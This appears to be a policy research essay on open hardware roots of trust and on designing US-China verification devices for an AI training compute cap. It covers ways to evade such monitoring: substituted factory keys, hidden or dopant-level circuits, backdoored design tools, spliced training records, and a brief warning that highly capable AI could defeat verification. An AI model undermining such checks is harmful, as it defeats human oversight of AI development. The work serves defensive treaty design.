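The vendor and the owner must both sign Caliptra's firmware. If two governments held the two signing keys, neither could change the firmware without the other. However, the vendor alone issues the original identity certificate at the factory, where somebody could load the same secret into several chips or substitute a false key in the certificate request. The CHIPS Alliance tells vendors to plan for both attacks.

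Owners can burn new random values into the fuses after delivery, which gives the chip a new key that someone who stole the factory secret can't derive. An inspector present when this happens could register the new key and rely less on the vendor afterwards. The programme for an October 2026 conference (CHIPS Alliance, 2026) includes a more general method that lets data-centre operators and their customers install their own certificates.

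The four founding companies decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), so any three can outvote the fourth. They also control who may use the Caliptra name. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* lists two companies with Chinese ties among the wider alliance's core members, but neither is one of the four with a vote. They are Futurewei, Huawei's American research company, and VeriSilicon, a chip design firm in Shanghai.

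Google and Microsoft committed to using Caliptra in the chips they design for their own data centres, and AMD committed to using it in its server chips. It is harder to establish which finished products contain Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance released version 2.1 in October 2025 with the quantum-resistant algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), and work on version 2.2 continued in 2026.

### Isolating programs on RISC-V

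A root of trust can identify the software on a server, but other mechanisms have to keep programs apart. Researchers at Berkeley published Keystone, an open system for isolating programs, in 2020. Its security monitor, a small program that runs at the processor's highest privilege level, uses a standard RISC-V feature to mark areas of memory that the operating system may not access. The processor can mark only a limited number of areas, so the basic design can protect only a few programs at once.

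Penglai, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, addresses this limit. Its 2021 design protects the tables that translate memory addresses, so the monitor can control individual pages instead of a few large areas. The researchers ran thousands of protected programs on one machine. The design required hardware changes, which they could make because RISC-V is open to extension, whereas a university can't modify a commercial Intel or Hygon processor in this way.

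*CoVE* (Sahita, Patra and colleagues, 2023) proposes similar protection for whole virtual machines. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time, but a separate security manager controls access to protected memory. A table records which pages are confidential, and the processor checks it when software tries to read or write a page. At one bit per 4,096-byte page, the table for a server with 1 TB of memory would take up 32 MB.

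On a Hygon server with CSV3, the security processor's firmware does this job. In CoVE, the security manager runs on the main processor, and the chip's root of trust measures it. If the security manager's developers published its code, a foreign verifier could read the rules that protect the data and check that the server had loaded them. Sahita and colleagues list hidden circuits and supply-chain attacks as threats, but a memory table would not stop a circuit that bypassed it.

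### What China has invested

Switzer reports that the Chinese government helped found the China RISC-V Alliance to reduce the country's reliance on x86 and Arm. Alibaba has designed RISC-V processors for cloud computing, and Shanghai-based StarFive makes RISC-V processors to replace Arm designs in data centres and industrial equipment. In March 2025, Reuters reported that eight government bodies were drafting guidance to encourage the use of RISC-V chips across China.

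The best-known open design is XiangShan, a 64-bit processor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' computing institute. The team sent the first version for manufacture in 2021. A group of companies and the Beijing city government back further development through the Beijing Institute of Open Source Chip. The team wrote XiangShan in Chisel, a hardware design language from Berkeley, and published it under a Chinese open-source licence, so American engineers can read it as freely as Chinese engineers can read OpenTitan.

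XiangShan is a main processor, not a root of trust, but it could complement a TPCM, which can't inspect the main processor's circuits. The standards for the TCM and TPCM describe what those modules must do, so a company could build either around a RISC-V core. It is unclear whether any Chinese company has done so and published the circuits. Such a chip would be the natural Chinese counterpart to OpenTitan.

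### Instructions for SM3 and SM4

In 2021, RISC-V International ratified a set of cryptographic instructions that covers SM3 and SM4 as well as AES and SHA-2. In 2023 it ratified versions for vector units, which process several numbers at once. The instructions are optional, so a chipmaker can support either country's algorithms, both or neither. XiangShan's source code includes instructions for both countries' algorithms.

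SM3 repeatedly uses two simple mixing steps. One of them is

P₀(x) = x ⊕ (x <<< 9) ⊕ (x <<< 17)

where ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ, and <<< moves the bits to the left, with those that fall off the end returning on the right. An ordinary processor needs two rotations and two ⊕ operations, or four instructions, while the SM3 extension does the whole step in one. The other mixing step has the same form. SM3 uses the two steps 64 + 52 = 116 times for every 64 bytes of data, so the extension saves 116 × 3 = 348 instructions.

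SM4 replaces each byte with another from a fixed table. Software that looks up the table in memory can leak the key, because the time a lookup takes depends on which entries are in the cache. The SM4 instruction avoids this leak by doing the replacement in a circuit. It handles one byte at a time, so encrypting a 16-byte block takes 4 instructions in each of 32 rounds, or 128 in all.

OpenTitan's accelerator has no instructions specific to SM2 or ECDSA, because both spend most of their time multiplying large numbers. It already handles P-256, and SM2's curve has the same size and form, so engineers could probably write an SM2 program for it. But the datasheet lists none of the three Chinese algorithms, and the ROM accepts only ECDSA and SLH-DSA signatures. Using SM2 for the earliest signature check would require a new ROM and therefore a new chip.

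Caliptra's policy would also have to change. Under its threat model, any algorithm not approved by the US agency NIST is considered to provide no security, and ChaCha20 is listed as an example. Many websites rely on ChaCha20, so this rule reflects American certification requirements more than known attacks. SM2, SM3 and SM4 would also fail this test, and a product with only American algorithms might fail a Chinese assessment.

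### What published source settles

| Point of control | What outsiders can do with an open design | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | See which ones the chip uses and add others to their own version | The body that decides what goes into the official version |
| Root key and certificates | Check how the chip is meant to create and protect its keys | Whoever holds the root key and issues the certificates |
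| Firmware-signing key | Read the firmware, compile it and compare hashes | Whoever can sign a different version |
| Manufacture | Order the chip from a factory they choose | The factory and the design tools |
| Official approval | Test the design in their own laboratory | The other government's decision to accept the result |

Open source helps most with algorithms and approval. It does little about the root key, which has to stay secret even if everything else is public. A company could publish every circuit in a chip and still certify a key that it kept on a laptop instead of in the chip.

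Manufacture is the hardest of the five to check. If a factory added 300 gates to Caliptra, the block would grow by about 0.02% and the published source would not change. OpenTitan's identity certificate includes a hash of the ROM, but the factory could issue a certificate with the published hash for a chip whose ROM contained different code. To detect either change, engineers would have to open some of the finished chips and compare them with the design.

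The design tools are another risk. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how a compiler could add a backdoor to a program whose source code was clean. The software that turns a circuit description into a layout could do something similar. Most of the leading tools come from American companies, and in May 2025 the US government told suppliers to stop selling them to China, then withdrew the order in July. Engineers can use a second company's tool to compare the finished layout with the source, but this helps only if the two tools don't share a fault.

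Publishing the source also does not guarantee that anyone will read it carefully. In 2024 an engineer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, an open-source compression program used by many versions of Linux, after noticing that logins took about half a second too long. A contributor had spent around two years gaining the project's trust. Part of the malicious code was in the packages users downloaded but not in the public source repository, so even a careful reader of the repository would have missed that part.

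OpenTitan and Caliptra have better defences than a small volunteer project. Google reports running more than 40,000 tests a night on OpenTitan, and Bryankel writes that outside firms check Caliptra's design mathematically. These methods are good at finding mistakes but less reliable at finding a planted weakness that meets every written requirement.

### American and Chinese objections

Switzer, a State Department official who wrote the paper on a sabbatical, argues that open hardware helps China by giving its companies designs that American export controls generally can't reach, and by turning chips into cheap commodities that Chinese factories are well placed to make. He fears that Beijing could hide harmful circuits in these chips and that American investigators would struggle to trace them. He also considers secrecy a useful first defence because attackers know less about a closed chip.

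Switzer's main example is a fictional crisis in 2028, in which hidden switches in Chinese-made voltage regulators disable American servers and replacing them takes 12 to 18 months. The scenario shows the danger of buying parts from a rival, but a factory could add the same switch to a closed design. His main remedy is to buy core components from trusted suppliers, which the United States could also do with an open design. Secrecy has also been a poor defence. Researchers broke AMD's early security processors and found weak keys in certified Infineon chips without access to published designs.

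His point about Chinese gains is harder to answer. XiangShan and Alibaba's processors show that Chinese companies benefit from RISC-V, and a shared root of trust would give them another tested design. But OpenTitan and Caliptra are already public, so Washington would reveal little by using either in a treaty device. The skills needed to manufacture and test the chips are more sensitive, and an agreement might require the two sides to share some of them.

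China has reason to worry about American influence over the projects. Americans dominate Caliptra's leadership, and its parent organisation, the Linux Foundation, is American. In October 2024 the developers of Linux removed about a dozen Russians from their list of maintainers because of sanctions, and Chinese engineers could face the same treatment. They could still copy and change the code, because the licence lets anyone do so. But a separate Chinese version would soon differ from the original, and the two countries would no longer be checking the same design.

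In October 2023 Reuters reported that members of Congress from both parties wanted the Commerce Department to restrict American work on RISC-V with China. The department said in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks, but it is unclear whether the review led to any rule on the instruction set. American controls on advanced chips depend on performance, regardless of instruction set, but the institute that developed XiangShan has been on the Entity List since December 2022. American engineers can read the institute's published code, but would probably need a licence to send it unpublished designs for a joint chip.

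## What this record requires of shared AI verification hardware

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train an AI model with more than 10²⁷ operations. Each runs data centres with 100,000 accelerators, and each accelerator performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A data centre therefore performs 10²⁰ operations a second and would reach the cap in about 116 days. The operator would have to divert about 32,000 accelerators to reach it secretly within a year. The host, the state whose data centre is being examined, has to convince the verifier that nobody did this. It also wants to keep its models, its data and control of its machines.

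The host can claim that its accelerators were only running finished models for customers. *Summary* (2026), by the Californian research institute MIRI, points out that most chips that run AI can also train it, so states need a way to check the host's claim.

### What researchers have proposed

The best-known design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes it for ARIA, a British government research funder. FlexHEG encloses each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a "guarantee processor" that monitors everything going in and out. Guarantee processors in thousands of cases could add up their counts and sign a statement that a model had stayed under the cap, without revealing the exact total. Opening a case would erase its keys. The design would be open source and would have to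 resist tampering by a state. Petrie and colleagues think this standard of security could take several years to reach.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Seven call for inspectors on site, four for verification features in the chips, four for separate devices, and three for re-running declared work.

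Some of these works directly discuss distrust between the United States and China. Baker and colleagues list untrusted supply chains among the problems with verification inside AI chips, "especially for hypothetical U.S.-China verification". *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is a working draft that uses an agreement between the two countries as its example. It doubts that either state would trust commercial vendors to resist a foreign government, or even their own. Koopmanschap and Barten leave sovereignty out of their analysis and consider only technical feasibility.

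China's record matters most for how the hardware is introduced. Petrie and colleagues expect early demand to come from companies that want to protect their models and from American export controls. In their scenario, data centres abroad would install the hardware to qualify for advanced chips, and governments would later adopt it for a treaty. Chinese officials would then first encounter it as a tool for enforcing American restrictions. The H20 dispute began with proposals for such tools, so a treaty device would probably be more acceptable to China if it were developed separately from export controls.

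### Who would control each arrangement

The two governments could organise verification in at least five ways.

| Arrangement | Algorithms | Root key | Firmware-signing key | Manufacture | Official approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip vendor's root | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor and its foundry | Host can refuse the chip |
| Host state's root | Host | Host | Host | Host | Verifier has little reason to accept it |
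| Two roots that must both sign | One set from each state | One each | One each | One each, if the chips are separate | Both |
| Open chip that both specify | Both agree | One chain each | Both must sign | A factory that both inspect | Both |
| Inspection, network taps and re-running | Each state's own | Each state's own | Each state's own | Each makes its own devices | Host must admit foreign equipment |

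The American and Chinese governments could each pressure their own vendors, so a vendor's root of trust is rarely neutral. If an American data centre used Nvidia accelerators, Beijing would also have to trust an American company's claims about its own customers. Washington would have the same problem with Huawei's accelerators in China.

The security features in today's accelerators may also be too weak. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies. In *SoK*, Wang, Huang and colleagues survey 51 designs for protecting work on accelerators and find that most lack something essential for correct attestation. Flaws in circuits usually can't be repaired, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They also suggest that a chip could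 drop the vendor's key and run only software that the verifier approves. The vendor would then no longer control the firmware, but the chip would still rely on the vendor's circuits.

The host's own root of trust fits Chinese law best and exposes the host to the least sabotage. It provides evidence little stronger than an official denial, because the state under suspicion issues the certificates. Its one use is to commit the host to detailed signed claims, such as that server 4,017 spent Tuesday answering customers' questions, which an inspector, a whistleblower or power-meter data could later disprove.

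### Two roots that must both sign

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that two rival blocs each design and make a security processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and their outputs would have to match. One bloc's case would sit inside the other's, so that neither bloc could reach the circuit that compares the outputs. As an example, they suggest that states might accept a rise in the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. The engineering has precedents in China, where the TPCM already runs beside a server's main processor, Huawei sells one framework for several standards, and Hygon servers combine reports from two roots of trust.

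If each root has a 5% chance of compromise, an outsider who needs both signatures has a 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% chance of forging a joint report, or one in 400. A host that wants to cheat already controls one of the roots, because its own authority certified the key and its own company signed the firmware. Its chance of forging the report is therefore 5%, the same as if only the verifier's root had signed.

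The second signature mainly protects the host. If only an American root signed the reports, the US could fabricate evidence that a Chinese data centre had broken the cap, and China would struggle to disprove it. With both signatures, neither government can fake or hide a violation without compromising the other's root.

The figure of one in 400 also depends on the two roots failing independently. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a shared flaw that opens both, and each root still has a total risk of 5%. The remaining risk for each is then about 3.06%, and the chance that both fail is

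0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306² ≈ 2.1%

which is more than eight times as high. If every flaw were shared, the second root would add nothing, and the chance would be 5%.

Two roots of trust could easily share flaws. If they sit on one die (a single piece of silicon), both depend on whoever laid out the rest of it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, so roots inside two leading accelerators might come from the same factory. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of hidden circuits mostly in early design and manufacture, the stages that roots from the same die or factory might share. AI could also find flaws in both roots at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be very difficult to build verification that highly capable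 AI can't defeat.

Even two sound roots will sign a false number if they both get it from the same component and that component misreports it. If an accelerator reported only half of its operations, the Chinese and American processors would both sign the false count. Each root therefore needs its own way to measure the work, such as a separate network connection or power sensor.

Requiring two signatures also lets either side block reports. Suppose the data centre has 12,500 servers with eight accelerators each, and every server reports once an hour, for a total of 300,000 reports a day. If each root fails to sign one report in 10,000 for innocent reasons, about 60 reports go missing every day, compared with 30 under a single root. Diverting 32,000 accelerators would affect 4,000 servers, far too many to hide among 60 failures, so the two states could agree on how many missing reports to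 tolerate. They would also need a limit because, as *A system overview* explains, a device can leak one bit of secret information each time it deliberately causes a fault.

A design that stops the accelerators when a signature is missing would be much harder for China to accept. In Aarne and Petrie's version, the device locks if the two outputs disagree, so either government could halt the other's data centre by making its own processor produce a wrong output. Beijing has objected to the mere possibility of remote shutdown in the H20. A missing signature should lead to an on-site inspection while the accelerators keep running.

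Aarne and Petrie's own analysis of incentives supports this. In their model, cheating pays only if

W × (1 − D) × P ≥ 1

where W is the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, D is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and P is the chance that the first cheat wins. With W = 1.5 and D = 10%, cheating pays only if P is at least 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. They conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules. A state that catches its rival cheating can respond at once if its own chips have no locks to remove. The model is simple, and it treats losing the race as no better than catastrophe, which makes racing look less attractive than some leaders may find it.

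The two states could add a root from a third country and accept reports signed by any two of the three roots. Neither side could then block reports alone. But a cheating host would have to compromise only one of the two roots it did not control, so its chance of success would rise from 5% to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

### A chip that both sides specify and check

Engineers from both countries could instead design one open chip together. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting from OpenTitan or Caliptra, but Aarne and Petrie expect that a sufficiently suspicious state would insist on a new design, in which each side had to justify every choice to the other. They mention speculation that the NSA weakened DES, an older American encryption standard. Requiring a published derivation for every constant would have prevented much of the suspicion about P-256 and SM2.

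Even if the blocs agree on a chip design, they still need to make sure the factory follows it. Aarne and Petrie recommend that representatives of each bloc work there permanently, that the machines be unable to make any other design without the representatives' permission, and that somebody other than the manufacturer test every chip. Customers would receive chips at random, so that a saboteur could not direct an altered batch to a chosen data centre. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique gives enough protection, and favours several layers of checks carried out by neutral third parties.

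Destroying a random sample of finished chips would be one of those layers. Inspectors remove a chip's layers one at a time, photograph each under an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design. If a fraction f of the chips is altered and the inspectors take n chips, the chance that they pick at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of chips are altered, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one altered chip. If 0.1% are altered, that chance falls to 26%, and the inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 chips to get back to 95%. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one device in 1,000, which would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices.

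Checking a small sample of monitoring chips could reveal large-scale cheating on a training cap. If every accelerator had its own monitoring chip, a host that wanted to hide 32,000 accelerators would have to alter about 32% of the chips, and checking eight would give a 95% chance of finding an altered one. A spy needs far fewer altered chips because, as Aarne and Petrie note, a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model. Sampling therefore protects the verifier against large-scale cheating much better than it protects the host against espionage. The host needs a different defence, such as a physical limit on how much data each monitoring chip can send out of the building.

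The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they sample. If they recognise only half, 300 samples give a 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%, chance of finding at least one. If they recognise none, no sample is large enough. *A system overview* cites researchers who built a hidden function into a chip by changing the impurities in its silicon. They added no circuits and didn't change the layout, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. The draft adds that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. It recommends that the field largely give up on trying to build general-purpose processors or AI accelerators that two rivals can both trust.

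That advice seems right for an accelerator with tens of billions of transistors, but less convincing for a small chip that only hashes and signs. A simpler chip has fewer places to hide something, and it is easier for each country to make its own version and compare the two.

### Checking with little trusted hardware

Arms-control inspectors have usually relied on physical measurements. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, they measured neutrons from warheads to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The paper argues that AI has no comparable test for harmful behaviour. A cap on computing power is easier to check, because computing uses electricity and large training runs need fast connections.

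The simplest check is to inspect the wiring. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre's accelerators are in separate groups of 300, with only slow links between groups. At 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, each group would need about 106 years to complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, but it could still run finished models for customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would allow such limits on connection speed. The check needs no attestation, but it would be less effective if researchers learned to train large models efficiently over slow links.

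Permitted training runs need fast links, so the verifier has to check them in another way. *A system overview* proposes network taps that copy traffic and send the verifier only hashes. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the host must produce the data behind them in a sealed room inside its own building. A computer from each side checks that the data match the hashes and repeats the calculation. A result leaves the room only if the computers agree. Each government needs to trust only its own computer, and the parts both must inspect are simple, such as a splitter that divides the light in an optical fibre.

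The accelerators that repeat the calculation do not have to be trustworthy either. A small device that the verifier trusts gives them the inputs but withholds the host's claimed answer, so they can't copy it. The device then compares their result with the host's.

Sampling reduces the computing power needed for verification. If the host divides a declared run into 10,000 segments and has faked 1% of them, re-running 300 has about a 95% chance of finding a fake and takes 3% of the original computing power. But the host might join records from different runs, leaving only a few false transitions for the verifier to find. To counter this, Baker and colleagues recommend testing every segment with checks that need little computing power, and using random starting values that the verifier can confirm. The random start also stops a host from declaring the second half of an oversized run as a new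 run.

Taps and re-running reveal little about work that the host never declared. To detect such work, the verifier can compare the data centre's total activity with its declarations. If a third of the accelerators were secretly training, the declared work would look slower than it should, or the building would use more power than the declared work required. Baker and colleagues caution that such estimates are imprecise. An error of 10% would be tolerable for one data centre, since a tenth of its capacity performs about 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, less than a third of the cap. With four such data centres, the same error could hide nearly 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year, and the verifier would have to make sure that the hidden accelerators at different sites could not work together.

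Baker and colleagues estimate that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds. The taps would therefore have to process the traffic immediately or keep only random samples.

None of the five arrangements can report on a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to be the first measure to fail as dangerous training comes to need fewer chips. They think satellites can reliably find facilities above 10 megawatts. At about 1.5 kilowatts each, 32,000 accelerators would use 48 megawatts, so satellites would find them in one building but might miss them if they were split evenly among five. MIRI recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of looking for buildings. That will be difficult in China, where many restricted Nvidia chips were smuggled in.

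*The Closing Window* (2026) describes two fallbacks for when a verifier trusts none of these methods. The host could reveal everything its chips run, or it could switch them off and let the rival's inspectors confirm that they are off. Revealing everything would expose state secrets, and switching the chips off would end all income from them, so both governments have good reason to pay for a better method.

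### Five requirements for a treaty device

A practical system would probably rely on wiring checks, taps and sampled re-running for its strongest evidence, and use small signing chips for routine reports. Those chips would need a replaceable signature algorithm from each country. Any way to replace an algorithm is also a way to install a weak one, but the designers can reduce this risk by keeping the old signature beside the new one for several years, so that a forger has to break both. The code that checks the first update has to be permanent, and it should require a signature under each country's algorithm.

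Each chip should also have two certificate chains, one from an American root key and one from a Chinese root key. The chip should generate its private keys internally while inspectors from both countries are present, and both governments should store the certificates at installation. Either government could still revoke its certificates in a crisis and leave the other without valid reports. No technical design can prevent this, but the treaty could treat an unexplained revocation like a refusal to admit inspectors. Both governments could still check earlier reports against the stored certificates.

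No firmware should run unless both states have signed it. This is the requirement most open to abuse, because a government that found a flaw could exploit it and veto the repair. Aarne and Petrie propose that firmware expire, perhaps after three months, and that some of the signatories be able to extend the old version if they can't all agree on a new one. They admit that a state might then secretly extend the old version for its own data centres. It would be safer to give firmware no expiry date, include the firmware version in every report, and give less weight to reports from a version with a known flaw. The states would then rely more on inspectors and taps, so a government would gain less by vetoing the repair.

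Both states should be able to check manufacture by observing the factory and inspecting random samples destructively. Nobody can prove that a chip contains nothing hidden, but the states do not need such proof if an American-made chip and a Chinese-made chip monitor the same server and the results are compared, because a false result from one will not match the other. Washington may still object to sharing manufacturing skills, but a small signing chip does not need the most advanced factory.

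Finally, the device needs approval under each side's law before anyone installs it. Approval alone may offer little protection, because China can open a security review at any time and Washington can halt exports overnight. The agreement should therefore name the approved models, exempt them and their spare parts from security reviews and export controls, and require notice before either side withdraws the exemption. Firmware needs a faster procedure. A simple Chinese cybersecurity review can take 55 working days, which is most of the roughly 65 that a version would last if versions expired after three months. An urgent repair could not wait that long, so the agreement would have to give a joint laboratory the power to approve it within days.
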